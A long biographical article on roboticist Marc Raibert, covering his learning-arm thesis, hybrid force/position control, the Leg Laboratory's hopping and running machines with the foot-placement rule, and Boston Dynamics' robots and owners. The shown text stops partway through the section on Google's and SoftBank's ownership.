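# Marc Raibert's career: the Leg Laboratory, Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute

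## Education, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the idea of a hopping robot, 1973 to 1980

Marc Raibert (born December 22, 1949) is an American roboticist who builds machines that keep their balance by moving. In the early 1980s, at Carnegie Mellon University, he built a one-legged robot that stayed upright by hopping. He later founded Boston Dynamics, the company that developed the robots BigDog, Spot and Atlas, and since 2022 he has led a robotics research institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. His posts since his doctorate:

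- 1977 to 1980: technical staff, Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA center that the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs
- 1980 to 1986: associate professor of computer science and robotics, Carnegie Mellon, where he founded the Leg Laboratory
- 1986 to 1995: professor of electrical engineering and computer science, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)
- From 1992: founder and chief executive of Boston Dynamics, later its chairman
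- From 2013: director of robotics at Google, after Google bought Boston Dynamics
- From 2022: founder and executive director of what is now the Robotics and AI Institute (RAI Institute), which SoftBank finished buying from Hyundai in November 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *SoftBank rachète le Robotics and AI Institute de Marc Raibert* (2026), a summary of a Robot Report story

The professorship dates appear in biographies from CBMM, an MIT research center (*Marc Raibert*), and the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute. They match almost word for word, so they probably share an origin and should not count as independent sources. The Org's *Marc Raibert*, a profile on a website of company organization charts, instead lists him at Carnegie Mellon from 1981 to 1985, with a doctorate in electrical engineering. The Org is wrong about the doctorate, since MIT's catalog entry for his thesis,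 *Motor control and learning by the state space model* (1977), lists the Department of Psychology. Raibert's own recollection also supports the dates 1980 to about 1986 for Carnegie Mellon.

### From neurophysiology to a robot arm

Raibert earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Northeastern University in Boston in 1973, then went to MIT for graduate work in neurophysiology, the study of how nerve cells function. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Marc Raibert*), he said the field frustrated him because he could not see how recording from single neurons would ever lead to an understanding of control or thought. He recalled taking a short course in 1974 with Berthold Horn, a professor in MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and following Horn back to the laboratory after class, where a robot arm lay on the table in perhaps a thousand pieces.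 "From that day on, I was a roboticist," he said.

No one seems to have recorded the visit at the time, but documents from the period are consistent with it. In May 1974 Horn and a colleague, Hirochika Inoue, wrote a working paper on the geometry of the laboratory arm that Raibert later used for his experiments. By January 1976 Raibert had written his own memo in the laboratory's series, *A State Space Model for Sensorimotor Control and Learning*, and the thesis record lists Horn and Whitman Richards as his advisers. These documents also suggest that his conversion was less abrupt than the anecdote implies. Raibert stayed in the psychology department, and his thesis was as much about how a nervous system might control a limb as about robots.

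### The 1977 thesis

The thesis starts from the observation that someone who can write a word on paper with the fingers can also write it on a blackboard with the whole arm, although the muscles and weights involved are quite different. Raibert took this to mean that the brain divides the job between two processes. One describes the path of the movement without accounting for the limb's mechanics. The other, which he set out to build, translates that path into forces for the particular limb.

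For a jointed arm the translation is hard because the joints affect one another. The pull of gravity at the shoulder depends on how far the elbow is bent, and a quick swing of the forearm pushes back on the upper arm. *A Model for Sensorimotor Control and Learning* (1978), the journal account of Raibert's thesis work, cited a full set of equations for a three-jointed limb with about 1,600 terms and 13,000 multiplications.

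His way around them was to stop treating the arm as one complicated object. Suppose the arm is passing through a particular posture at a particular speed. At that moment gravity, friction and the forces between moving joints all have fixed values, and so does the arm's resistance to acceleration. The long equations then shrink to

T = J·a + K

where T is the set of motor torques (turning forces), a is the set of joint accelerations, J is a table of numbers for the arm's inertia, and K lumps together gravity, friction and the rest. J and K change from one posture and speed to another, but they change smoothly. Raibert therefore divided all the possible combinations of joint position and joint speed into small cells and stored one J and one K for each cell. To plan a movement, the computer cut the desired path into slices of 60 milliseconds, looked up the cell for each slice and calculated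 the torques.

The numbers in J and K came from practice. Each time the arm moved, the computer recorded the torques it had commanded and the accelerations that resulted. With three joints, J holds nine unknown numbers and K holds three. One measurement supplies three equations, so four measurements from the same cell are enough to solve for all twelve. Raibert used eight to reduce the effect of noise. Oddly, the desired movement does not appear in the calculation, a point Raibert stressed. The computer never worked out how far the arm had missed its target and never corrected an error. The arm's movements improved because the computer had better records of how it responded to given torques. Methods that reduce error step by step can get stuck at a mediocre solution, but this method avoided that problem because it did not search for one.

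Raibert tested the scheme on three joints of a roughly human-sized arm controlled by a PDP-11/45 minicomputer. The table had six dimensions, a position and a speed for each joint, and each dimension was divided into ten ranges, giving a million cells. It began empty, and the first movements were poor. Over 3,000 practice trials the errors fell, with sudden improvements whenever the arm first supplied data for a new cell. Raibert then changed the arm's mechanics by fixing a 0.19-kilogram weight to the last link in some runs and attaching a spring in others. Performance got worse, then recovered over roughly the next 2,500 trials as new measurements displaced old ones. He could speed up the recovery by giving recent data more weight, but this made the arm's behavior noisier and sometimes unstable.

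Raibert also tested whether practicing one movement improved others. He chose five movements that ended at the same point but started from different places, and had the arm practice only one of them for 2,400 trials. All five improved, and the ones most like the practiced movement improved most. He found the same pattern when he repeated the experiment with the arm practicing a different movement from the set. This was partly because each table look-up averaged a cell with its neighbors, so data from one path helped with paths nearby.

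The method had two limits. First, the computer calculated the torques in advance and did not correct them during the movement. Raibert conceded that few practical uses could tolerate the imprecision, and he left the combination of planning and feedback for later work. Second, the table grew rapidly with the number of joints. Three joints gave a million cells, and six joints, divided equally finely, would give a trillion. Storage did not have to grow that fast, since cells the arm never visited could stay empty, but practice had to fill every cell that a new movement would cross. In *Manipulator control using the configuration space method* (1978), Raibert and Horn organized the table by joint position alone and computed its contents once for each arm. A version planned for a research arm needed only about 250,000 memory locations, but the arm no longer learned by filling the table through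 practice. *Tabular Control of Balance in a Dynamic Legged System*, a later paper on running machines, again uses a large precomputed table, and keeps it manageable by leaving out the quantities that vary in much the same way on every stride.

### Controlling force and position at JPL

Raibert had moved to JPL by November 1977, when the journal received his thesis paper with his address there. He remembers spending three years at the laboratory. The best-documented result of his time there is a method for controlling a robot arm while it is touching something, which he developed with John Craig. By the time the method was published, Craig had gone on to graduate study at Stanford.

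When a robot hand wipes a table top, the controller should govern its position along the table so that it follows a path. Toward the table, the controller should hold the pressing force steady and let the position vary, because hard surfaces barely give. With the stiffness values that Raibert and Craig used in their simulation, a hand aimed a tenth of a millimeter too low would press with roughly 40 newtons, about the weight of a four-kilogram bag, and a hand aimed slightly too high would lose contact.

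In their 1981 paper, *Hybrid Position/Force Control of Manipulators*, Raibert and Craig turned this into a general method. The programmer picks a set of directions that suits the task and marks each one with a 1 for force control or a 0 for position control. For wiping a table, the direction into the surface gets a 1 and the direction along it a 0. Many times a second, the computer compares the measured force and position with the desired values. It discards the force errors in the 0 directions and the position errors in the 1 directions, converts the remaining force and position errors into two sets of joint torques, and sends their sum to the motors.

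The hybrid method was new in combining position and force control at every joint. Pressing harder on a table usually takes a contribution from all of a robot's joints, because the direction into the table rarely lines up with any one of them. An earlier method, by Richard Paul and Bruce Shimano, assigned force control to particular joints and then corrected the resulting position errors on later cycles. The hybrid method avoided those errors by using every joint to control both position and force at once.

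The experiments used two joints of an arm pressing against a movable table, with strain gauges in the wrist to measure force. When the desired force jumped by 1, 5 or 10 newtons, the arm matched it in about 0.15 seconds and then stayed within 1 newton of the target. When the table backed away at 0.65 centimeters a second, the hand kept contact throughout, and the force stayed within 1.75 newtons of the 5-newton target except as the table started and stopped. With a third joint added, the arm pushed a peg 15.9 millimeters wide into a hole with 0.025 millimeters to spare. These are good results for a narrow test. Raibert and Craig acknowledged that the method required a lot of computation, and that its predecessor, which needed less, already ran on six joints with the minicomputers of the day. They expected faster chips to solve this problem.

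Featherstone, Sonck Thiebaut and Khatib (1999) later showed that some contact tasks do not fit the scheme at all, because no single set of perpendicular directions can separate those in which force is controlled from those in which position is controlled. They were generalizing what roboticists by then called the Raibert-Craig model.

Raibert's time at JPL is also the part of his early career for which the record depends least on his memory. The 1981 paper names the NASA contract that funded the work, and NASA circulated the method in a technical brief, *Hybrid Position/Force Control of Robot Manipulators*.

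### The slow walker

While still a graduate student, Raibert recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he went to a conference on the biology of legged movement, in Philadelphia as he remembered it. Nearly all the talks were about animals or people, but one roboticist showed a six-legged machine that walked very slowly and always kept at least three feet on the ground.

That machine was statically stable. A table stands because its weight falls inside the area its legs mark out, and a walker that always keeps three well-placed feet on the ground stays up the same way. It can stop at any point in its stride without falling, but it has to move slowly, because at speed its momentum can tip it over even when its feet are in the right places. A running animal has no foot on the ground for part of each stride, may be falling forward or to one side when it lands, and would topple if it stopped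 mid-stride. It stays up through dynamic balance, placing each foot so that the next push corrects the fall.

Raibert's reaction to the walker was "wow, that's wrong." He explained in the interview that people and animals bounce. They have to predict where they will be when they land, and their tendons and muscles store energy from one step and return it in the next. He decided to try the opposite of the table-like walker he had seen, a machine with a single leg and no stable stance.

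Raibert later doubted that he had understood all of this reasoning when he first had the idea. He was initially interested in the energy of bouncing, with a spring in the leg and a motor to keep it going, and saw the importance of balance only later. He also said that he had not been thinking about useful machines. He hoped to get closer to the fundamentals of how animals work, but from day to day he was mostly trying to make some progress and, if he could, impress his colleagues. In his 1986 article *Legged Robots*, however, he gave two serious reasons to study legs, the first of which was practical. Wheeled and tracked vehicles could reach only about half of the earth's land, so there was a need for vehicles that could cross ground where wheels fail. His practical reasons may well have developed as he built the machines.

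### Three thousand dollars and a suitcase

The hopping robot began when Ivan Sutherland, a computer graphics pioneer who held an endowed chair at Caltech, encouraged Raibert to take on a project there while Raibert was at JPL. Raibert listed three projects and deliberately made the first and last sound dull so that Sutherland would pick the second, a "pogo stick robot." Sutherland did, and gave him about $3,000 from the funds of his chair. Raibert built a first model himself in the workshop, but it did not work.

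The two men took it to Washington anyway. Sutherland had once worked at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and Raibert said visitors could then walk in and go down the hallway to see who was there. They found Craig Fields, a program manager who later became the agency's director, and opened a small suitcase containing the hopper's skeleton. Fields wanted to fund it. Raibert was about to leave JPL and had not settled on his next post. When he arrived at Carnegie Mellon in 1980, Fields sent $250,000.

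Raibert's own account is the only evidence for the list, the suitcase and both sums of money, but documents confirm that DARPA was the sponsor. *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion* (Raibert, Brown and colleagues, 1983), the Carnegie Mellon group's second report to DARPA, covers October 1981 to December 1982, so the agency was funding the work within about a year of his arrival. Sutherland's interest in legs is also documented. His *Summary-Walking Machine Final Report* (1983) describes a 1,600-pound, gasoline-powered machine that his own firm had built to carry a driver. Although it had six legs, it was not the walker Raibert had seen at the conference several years earlier.

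Raibert had also learned from the failed model that he needed better engineering than he could do himself. At Carnegie Mellon he hired Ben Brown, second author on the DARPA report, and he recalls that they had a simplified hopper working in about 1982.

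## The Leg Laboratory's experiments at Carnegie Mellon and MIT, 1980 to 1995

The hopper that Raibert and Brown had working in 1982 consisted of a body and one springy, telescoping leg. One actuator swung the leg at the hip, and another pushed along the leg, in line with the spring. A mechanical constraint kept the machine in a vertical plane, so it could travel forward and back, rise and fall, and tip forward or backward, but could not fall sideways. A cable connected it to its power supply and control computer.

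Research on walking machines had concentrated on gait, the order in which the feet move. In his 1986 article, Raibert questioned whether gait was as central as people assumed. A machine with one leg has only one gait, so he could study balance by itself. K. Matsuoka had already built a one-legged machine that hopped about once a second while lying on a table tilted 10 degrees, which reduced the pull of gravity along the table to about a sixth of normal. H. Miura and I. Shimoyama had built a two-legged machine that balanced actively as it walked. Raibert's hopper worked upright, under full gravity, and he used the same control method on machines with two and four legs.

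### Height, attitude and speed

Raibert divided running into three jobs and gave each its own controller.

Hopping height depended on the energy in the bounce. During each stance the leg added energy by pushing against the floor, while mechanical losses took energy away. Higher hops lose more energy, so for a given push the machine settled at the height where the gain equaled the loss, and a harder push raised that height.

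Body attitude, the angle at which the body tips forward or back, was the job of the hip. During stance the hip actuator applied a torque of

torque = −k₁(φ − φ_d) − k₂ω

where φ is the body's angle, φ_d is the desired angle and ω is the rate at which the body is tipping. The gains k₁ and k₂ are numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts. It worked only during stance, when the machine's weight kept the foot from slipping. In flight, swinging the leg forward for the next landing also tipped the body, and the controller had to correct that error after touchdown.

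Forward speed depended on where the foot landed. While the machine was in the air, the computer calculated

x_f = vT/2 + k(v − v_d)

- x_f is the distance ahead of the hip at which the foot should land (strictly, ahead of the point below the center of gravity)
- v is the actual forward speed
- v_d is the desired forward speed
- T is the stance time, which the computer took to be the same as on the previous hop
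- k is a gain

The term vT/2 is the landing point for steady running, which Raibert called the neutral point. During stance the body travels about vT. If the foot lands in the middle of that distance, the body slows and sinks until it is above the foot, compressing the leg spring, then regains the same speed as the spring extends. If the foot lands closer to the hip, the body spends more of the stance ahead of the foot, tips forward and speeds up; if it lands farther out, the body slows down. The second term, k(v − v_d), moves the foot away from the neutral point in proportion to the error in speed.

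Suppose the machine is running at 2.0 meters a second, the desired speed is 2.2, the stance lasts 0.15 seconds and k is 0.05 seconds. The neutral point is 2.0 × 0.15 / 2 = 0.15 meters ahead of the hip. The correction is 0.05 × (2.0 − 2.2) = −0.01 meters. The foot lands 0.14 meters ahead of the hip, slightly behind the neutral point, which makes the body speed up. To put the foot there, the computer would swing a 0.6-meter leg about 13.5 degrees forward of vertical.

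The three jobs affect one another. For example, a hip torque that levels the body also pushes the machine forward or back. Each controller treated the effects of the other two as disturbances and corrected for them as it would for an outside push. Raibert thought this division of control mattered more than the details of the individual controllers, none of which he had optimized.

Raibert and Brown reported in *Experiments in Balance With a 2D One-Legged Hopping Machine* (1984) that the planar hopper could hop in place, run at a chosen speed and leap over obstacles. Its top speed was about 2.6 miles an hour (1.2 meters a second).

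### Hopping in three dimensions

The obvious objection was that the constraint helped the machine balance. The next hopper, which ran in 1983, had no outside support and had an extra hip joint that let the leg swing sideways as well as forward and back.

The group's planar controllers needed little change to work in three dimensions. Films of a kangaroo on a treadmill showed that nearly all of its motion lay in one vertical plane, and Sesh Murthy, a member of the group, realized that the directions of travel and gravity define that plane for any hopper. The planar controllers still worked within it. The group added a sideways part to the foot-placement calculation, which turned the plane and so steered the machine.

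*Experiments in Balance With a 3D One-Legged Hopping Machine* (Raibert, Chepponis and Brown, 1984) described the new control method as a direct generalization of the old one, with "surprisingly little additional complication." The machine hopped in place and followed simple paths across the laboratory. *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion Progress Report* (Raibert, Brown and colleagues, 1983) gave its top speed as 2.2 meters a second, nearly twice that of the planar hopper.

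### Four legs as two, and two as one

The same progress report described the design of a four-legged machine that resembled four of the three-dimensional hoppers mounted on a common frame. The machine was about a meter long, had a 25-kilogram body, and was trotting by 1984.

To control its four-legged machine, the group borrowed an idea from Sutherland's six-legged vehicle, in which a hydraulic circuit made two legs carry load as though they were one. Sutherland called the combined leg a virtual leg. A trotting animal uses its legs in diagonal pairs, and if the two legs of each pair always act together, the animal is in effect a biped. A running biped has only one foot on the ground at a time, so the group's method for one-legged machines can control whichever leg is in use. *Running on Four Legs As Though They Were One* (Raibert, Chepponis and Brown, 1986) describes the approach.

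For the substitution to work, the computer had to make each real pair behave like its virtual leg. It divided the virtual leg's thrust and hip torque equally between the two legs, made their feet land and lift off together, and placed each foot the same distance ahead of its own hip. The three controllers then ran as before. The group got three gaits from nearly the same program by changing which legs were paired. Diagonal pairs gave a trot, the two legs on each side gave a pace, and the front and rear pairs gave a bound. The machine had run with all three gaits by 1987.

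In measurements that Raibert and colleagues published in the laboratory's 1989 report from MIT, the two feet of a pair usually landed within 12 milliseconds of each other during trotting. Speed control was less accurate, and in one trotting run the actual speed stayed about 0.3 meters a second from the desired speed. Raibert attributed such errors to known limitations of the velocity control.

The analogy also fit pacing and bounding less well, because in those gaits the midpoint between the hips of each pair of legs is not under the middle of the body. The feet landed off-center on alternating sides, which made the body roll in the pace and pitch by about 18 degrees each way in the bound. The errors canceled over a full stride, so the machine kept running.

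The bound was stable even without active control of the body's pitch. Karl Murphy, another member of the group, had found the same self-stabilizing behavior in a computer simulation in 1983. The result suggested that a machine's masses and springs could help balance it, an idea the laboratory pursued for the next decade.

### Bipeds that ran, climbed and somersaulted

Jessica Hodgins and Jeff Koechling, two of Raibert's students, worked on a two-legged robot that first ran in 1985. A boom held it to a circular track about 16 meters around and kept it from falling sideways. The computer treated one leg at a time as active and controlled it with the method used for one-legged robots, while keeping the other leg short so that it cleared the floor. At first the movement of the legs rocked the body about 20 degrees on each stride. The group reduced the rocking to about 6 degrees by making the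 idle leg swing opposite to the active one.

Koechling studied what limits running speed. The biped reached 9.5 miles an hour in 1985 and 11.5 in 1986. With legs 18 centimeters longer, springs about twice as stiff and a correction for drag in the hip actuators, it ran at 5.9 meters a second, or 13.1 miles an hour, for more than 40 meters. The 1989 report dates this record to 1988. *Dynamic Legged Locomotion in Robots and Animals* (Raibert, Playter and colleagues, 1995) lists it under 1989, but the earlier report is more likely to be right because it was written closer to the event.

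The foot-placement rule controls speed by choosing where the foot lands, but on rough ground the foot has to land wherever there is a good foothold. To deal with this conflict, Hodgins compared three ways of changing the length of a step: altering the forward speed, the time in the air or the time on the ground. Changing the speed gave the widest range of step lengths, from 0.1 to 1.1 meters, with an average error of 7 centimeters. The biped used these methods to jump over obstacles and to run up and down three stairs, each seven inches high. Hodgins did not address how a robot would see the stairs or choose its footholds.

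She and Raibert also programmed the biped to do a forward flip, in 1986. The machine hopped to bring both legs together, jumped, pitched its body forward, pulled in its legs and extended them again to land. Much of this was preprogrammed. On the takeoff step, for instance, the computer waited 36 milliseconds, opened the hip valves to 85 percent of maximum and shut them off when the body reached a specified rate of rotation. The normal running controllers controlled the rest of the movement. When all its parts were working properly, the machine landed nine flips out of ten.

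A fixed recipe depends on every jump starting in nearly the same way, and the boom helped to ensure that. Robert Playter, a doctoral student at MIT, worked with Raibert on a harder problem, a biped with no boom. The robot did simple running in 1989 and somersaulted in 1992. Its running was less regular, so the computer had to make corrections while the robot was in the air. The robot rotated faster with its legs pulled in and slower with them extended. Going from fully tucked to fully extended slowed its rotation to 81 percent of the tucked rate, which gave the computer a modest range for adjusting the angle at landing. The robot also landed with its feet apart to reduce the effect of sideways tilt. On its best day, it completed seven somersaults in ten attempts, but the 1995 report gives no overall success rate.

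### The book, the move and the laboratory's people

In 1986 the MIT Press published Raibert's book *Legged Robots That Balance*, along with a videotape, *Machines That Run*. His article of that year, an excerpt from the book with a few changes, describes the machines and his attempt to apply their principles to animals. A runner at steady speed has to gain as much speed as it loses during each stride, and the robots did this by making the second half of each stance roughly mirror the first. Raibert looked for the same symmetry in films of a cat on a treadmill and a person on a track, and found that both fitted reasonably well. This evidence is suggestive, but it came from only two subjects and does not show how an animal's nervous system produces a symmetrical stride.

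Raibert moved to MIT the same year. According to its reports, the laboratory was at Carnegie Mellon from 1981 to 1986 and at MIT from 1987, which is consistent with a move during 1986. The work continued through the move. Hodgins and Koechling contributed to the 1989 MIT report and received their doctorates from Carnegie Mellon that year.

Raibert did much of this work with colleagues. Ben Brown co-wrote the main papers on the hoppers and the quadruped, and Michael Chepponis co-wrote papers on the three-dimensional hopper and the quadruped. Brown and Woojin Lee later developed a leg with rotating joints and a flexible fiberglass foot, because the telescoping legs were heavy, unreliable and hard to build.

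At MIT the laboratory took on a wider range of projects. A kangaroo-like robot with a tail ran at 1.8 meters a second in 1992, and the following year it appeared with the three-dimensional biped in the film *Rising Sun*. Playter, who finished his doctorate in 1994, built a doll with spring-mounted arms and no motors, sensors or computer. When thrown into the air, it could complete triple somersaults with its body straight, a maneuver in which a rigid body would start to twist. By January 1995 the group was also simulating cockroaches to find out whether insects could run dynamically.

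After Raibert left, Gill Pratt led the laboratory. Its later robots were mostly walkers whose electric motors drove the joints through springs. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of actuator as a response to the stiffness of heavily geared joints, which makes the joints vulnerable to impacts with the ground.

### Cables, pumps and hand-set numbers

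The running machines set their records on laboratory floors or a treadmill, and when the quadruped crossed the room, someone ran behind it carrying its cable. The planar biped weighed about 15 kilograms, but its hydraulic pump stood elsewhere in the laboratory and had a motor rated at 7.5 kilowatts. The biped used an average of 1.8 kilowatts to hop in place and 2.7 to run at 4 meters a second. A machine carrying its own engine, fuel and computer would have been much heavier, and these experiments could not show that it would still run. Boston Dynamics took up that problem years later with BigDog.

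People also did much of the adjusting. An operator set the quadruped's leg lengths for each phase of the stride from a control panel, and the group manually set the spacing of its feet for pacing. For the flips, people watched each attempt and changed the numbers for the next one. Robert Ringrose, another member of the MIT group, later wrote a program that automated this kind of tuning. It could compensate for a threefold increase in a quadruped's body mass, but only in simulation.

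The evidence is strongest for the claim Raibert cared about most, that one simple method of balance could work on many bodies. The group demonstrated the method on physical machines with one, two and four legs, and published recordings of individual runs, including their errors. There is much less evidence on reliability, because the group rarely reported how often a machine fell during ordinary running.

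### The foot-placement rule today

Some of Raibert's colleagues thought the problem was a waste of time. Raibert wrote in 1986 that the perceived difficulty of active balance had discouraged people from building such machines. The later history of the field supports his view. Frey and colleagues credit his work with shifting the field from static to dynamic stability, though one of them is affiliated with the institute Raibert now leads.

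Engineers still use the foot-placement rule, now generally known as the Raibert heuristic. *Dual-MPC Footstep Planning for Robust Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes it as "widely adopted" because it is simple and takes little computing, but notes that it does not optimize for energy use or adapt to varied terrain. Researchers also use it in reinforcement learning. In *FT-WBC* (2026), the training score includes a term for how closely the robot's feet match the rule's landing points.

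*Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) still uses the foot-placement rule, with a gain of 0.03, to choose the footholds of a simulated 15-kilogram quadruped. A learned controller then shifts each foothold by up to half a meter in each direction and also adjusts the robot's speed, height, timing and forces. When subjected to sudden changes of velocity, the robot stayed up in 77 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for a conventional controller that used a similar rule without learning. Of the learned adjustments, the foothold shifts contributed most. The rule was evidently a workable default, but learning could improve on it considerably when the disturbances were large.

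The limits of Raibert's rule are clearer on rough ground. In *Multi-Rate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Wall-Supported Bipedal Locomotion of Quadrupedal Robots*, Chunawala, Kim and Akbari Hamed (2026) simulated a quadruped walking upright on its hind legs with its front feet braced against the walls of a narrow corridor. They compared Raibert's rule with a planner that chooses footholds and forces together over the next 0.2 seconds. The two performed almost identically on a flat floor. On 250 tracks scattered with wooden blocks, the planner succeeded 2.9 times as often at high speed, partly because it could give the front and rear legs different step lengths. The planner still took its reference step length from Raibert's rule and calculated adjustments to it.

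## Boston Dynamics from 1992: machines, owners and the move from chief executive to chairman

Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 and remained a professor at MIT until 1995. His group had developed software for simulating the physics of moving bodies, and he recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had planned to use it for purposes other than building robots. The first employee, Nancy Cornelius, also served as chief financial officer for ten years. Playter, Raibert's former student, joined in 1994.

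### From simulation back to robots

One early product, DI-Guy, put realistic human figures into computer simulations. Boston Dynamics used it in work for the US Navy, which wanted interactive scenes to replace its training videos on launching aircraft. According to HRI Podcast's *The Story Of Boston Dynamics* (2022), Playter said early funding allowed the company to develop its fundamental technology.

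In the late 1990s the company also built a trainer for surgeons. The user looked down into a mirror at a computer-generated patient and worked beneath it with tools attached to devices that pushed back on the hands as tissue would. The user stitched together tubes such as blood vessels, and the software scored the result by rules that surgeons had supplied, such as not tearing the tissue. At a trade show, surgeons kept coming back to beat one another's posted scores, but the trainer did not make money. Raibert had expected surgeons to pay for training, but they thought he should pay them for their expertise. Hospitals might have bought the trainer, but the company had only 12 to 15 people and no investors, and could not afford to pursue them. He and Playter ended the project.

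Work for Sony brought the company back to robots. Raibert said it "got us back where we belonged." Sony's robot dog, Aibo, walked slowly, and the two companies worked together on a version that could run, meeting every week by video link for several years. Boston Dynamics engineers replaced the legs on some Aibos with legs of their own design and got them running. They also wrote programming tools for Qrio, a small Sony humanoid. The running Aibo was a technical success, but it was so small that it seemed to scamper, and it was interesting to watch only in slow motion.

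### BigDog and LS3

BigDog (2005) was the company's first widely known robot. DARPA paid for it, hoping for a robotic pack mule that could follow soldiers over ground too rough for vehicles. According to Raibert, the agency received 42 proposals for its biodynamics program and funded three, including BigDog and a climbing robot.

Unlike the Leg Laboratory's machines, BigDog carried everything it needed: a gasoline engine, the hydraulic system the engine powered, a computer and sensors. It also had knees, and springs lower in its legs let it bounce somewhat like the hoppers. Raibert credited Martin Buehler, whom he hired from McGill University, with getting the robot "out of the lab and into the mud."

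BigDog was designed to carry 340 pounds at 4 miles an hour and to climb slopes of up to 35 degrees. To pass DARPA's test, the robot had to walk the Guadalcanal Trail, a hiking route at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Raibert said it took years to reach that standard. Even then, BigDog kept its balance and placed its own feet but relied on a skilled operator walking nearby to see the terrain and choose the route.

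That division of labor was easy to miss in the company's popular BigDog videos, and some viewers criticized them because a person was driving the robot. Raibert said he now understood the complaint. The company had wanted to show a machine climbing a hill on legs, while viewers wanted to know whether it could navigate on its own. The videos are good evidence that BigDog could balance on rough ground, but they don't show any autonomy.

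DARPA and the Marine Corps then backed a larger, tougher successor, the Legged Squad Support System, or LS3. Boston Dynamics designed it to carry 400 pounds, and it could walk 20 miles on a tank of fuel. Raibert recalled two stunts, loading an LS3 with about 1,000 pounds and having one LS3 carry another. LS3 could also follow spoken commands, but soldiers found it hard to talk near the robot because it might act on words meant for someone else.

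The military eventually shelved its gasoline-powered pack robots because they were too loud to take into combat. Boston Dynamics' WildCat, a quadruped that ran at 19 miles an hour on flat ground, was also loud. It had a go-kart engine, and people three buildings away complained when the company ran it in the parking lot.

### Atlas

Raibert was not keen on humanoid robots at first. He cared about what a machine could do and felt that part of the appeal of a human shape was cosmetic. He changed his mind after the company began building them and he saw how strongly people, including other engineers, responded.

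Boston Dynamics gave its earlier humanoid, PETMAN, a human shape so that it could test chemical protection suits. The company then developed Atlas from PETMAN. DARPA funded Atlas as a search and rescue robot, and teams used it in the agency's Robotics Challenge. Boston Dynamics supplied the robots but did not compete.

Making a humanoid this agile took a lot of work on hydraulics. Raibert said that most valves still followed 1950s aircraft designs, so his engineers developed smaller and lighter ones. They also packed a motor, pump, filters, valves and cooling into a unit the size of a football that weighed five kilograms and delivered five kilowatts.

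Atlas's best-known feats come from videos, and Raibert has been unusually open about how one of them was made. In the video, probably the company's "Parkour Atlas" of October 2018, the robot bounds up three large steps. The sequence took 109 attempts over about six weeks, with engineers reprogramming the robot along the way. In some attempts Atlas collapsed at the start, its vision system misjudged the target, or a part broke and sprayed oil. Raibert said that once the robot had managed the climb, it succeeded a high percentage of the time, but he gave no figure. The video shows that Atlas could make the climb, but Raibert's statement is the only evidence that it could do so reliably.

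Raibert was the final editor of most of the company's videos until around 2020. His rule was to do something worth showing and then show it without titles or explanation. He had learned from the three-dimensional hopper that audiences appreciated a robot's balance only after seeing it fall. The lack of explanation made the videos effective, but it also meant they omitted details an engineer would ask about, such as the number of attempts and the operator's role.

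In April 2024 Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas and introduced an all-electric one for industrial work. According to American Bazaar, a 5-foot-9-inch, 200-pound version practiced sorting roof racks at Hyundai's new factory in Georgia in October 2025, without a person controlling it. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) repeats Boston Dynamics' own specifications, which include a reach of 7.5 feet and a lifting capacity of 110 pounds.

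Atlas production is far below the level Hyundai plans. Hyundai intends to put 25,000 Atlas robots to work in Hyundai and Kia factories over the next several years and to build a US plant with capacity for 30,000 robots a year, or 2,500 a month, according to Huxiu's *波士顿动力任命AI老将罗希特·普拉萨德为新任CEO，加速Physical AI商业化* (2026). In May 2026 Boston Dynamics was making about four a month, according to a Semafor report that Pearl cited. In September 2026 a training center for Atlas opened at the Georgia site, where the robots are learning to arrange car parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Hyundai expects to begin using them for sorting parts in 2028 and for assembly in 2030.

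### Spot

Spot began with a question from Google co-founder Larry Page after Google bought Boston Dynamics. Raibert remembered Page asking whether he could make a robot of about 60 pounds that would be less intimidating in a house than BigDog. Boston Dynamics had already replaced the gasoline engine with a battery in one quadruped, but its legs were still hydraulic. The prototype for Page was the company's first all-electric robot. The public first saw it in June 2016, when it weighed 55 pounds.

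Spot travels at about 3 miles an hour, roughly human walking speed, according to VentureBeat's *Boston Dynamics CEO on the company's top 3 robots*, a November 2019 interview with Raibert. Spot's engineers left out the leg springs that had been carried over from the hoppers to BigDog, and relied more on computation. The controller predicts the robot's motion over the next second or two, whereas the Leg Laboratory's rule covered only the time up to the next landing. The controller then works out where the feet should go given any obstacles, begins to move, and repeats the calculation about a tenth of a second later.

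Boston Dynamics' progress was clearest at Quantico, where, years after BigDog's trials, the company returned to the Guadalcanal Trail with an electric precursor of Spot. Raibert said a complete amateur could take it up and down the trail on the first try. The comparison was not controlled, but the new robot required much less skill to operate than BigDog had on the same trail.

Spot's videos also became more informative. In one from November 2017, the robot opens a door while an engineer interferes. Many viewers found its persistence creepy. Raibert wanted to show that the robot could cope when things went wrong, which a clean run would not have shown. One such clip is still little evidence of how often the robot succeeded.

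Spot was the first robot Boston Dynamics sold commercially. The company began leasing it to selected customers in late September 2019, made its programming tools public the following January, and put it on general sale in June 2020 for $74,500. By December it had sold hundreds to power utilities, construction firms, mines and others. In his 2024 interview, Raibert said about 1,500 were in use, many of them doing daily work such as reading gauges and recording the heat and sound of machinery. He still thought robots like these were close to being commercially viable, but not quite there.

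### Google, SoftBank and Hyundai

Boston Dynamics had no outside investors for its first two decades. Google bought it in December 2013 for an undisclosed price, after buying eight other robotics companies in six months. Andy Rubin, who had created Android, led the effort. Raibert said he was excited by Rubin's and Google's "ability to think very, very big," and he became Google's director of robotics.

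After Rubin left in 2014, the team struggled to find its place, according to former employees cited in Reuters' *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017). According to PYMNTS's *Softbank Buys Robotics Company Boston Dynamics From Google*, Google never made clear what it wanted from the company, which also stopped seeking DARPA contracts and was reportedly for sale by March 2016. However, Google's ownership did produce the request that led to Spot.

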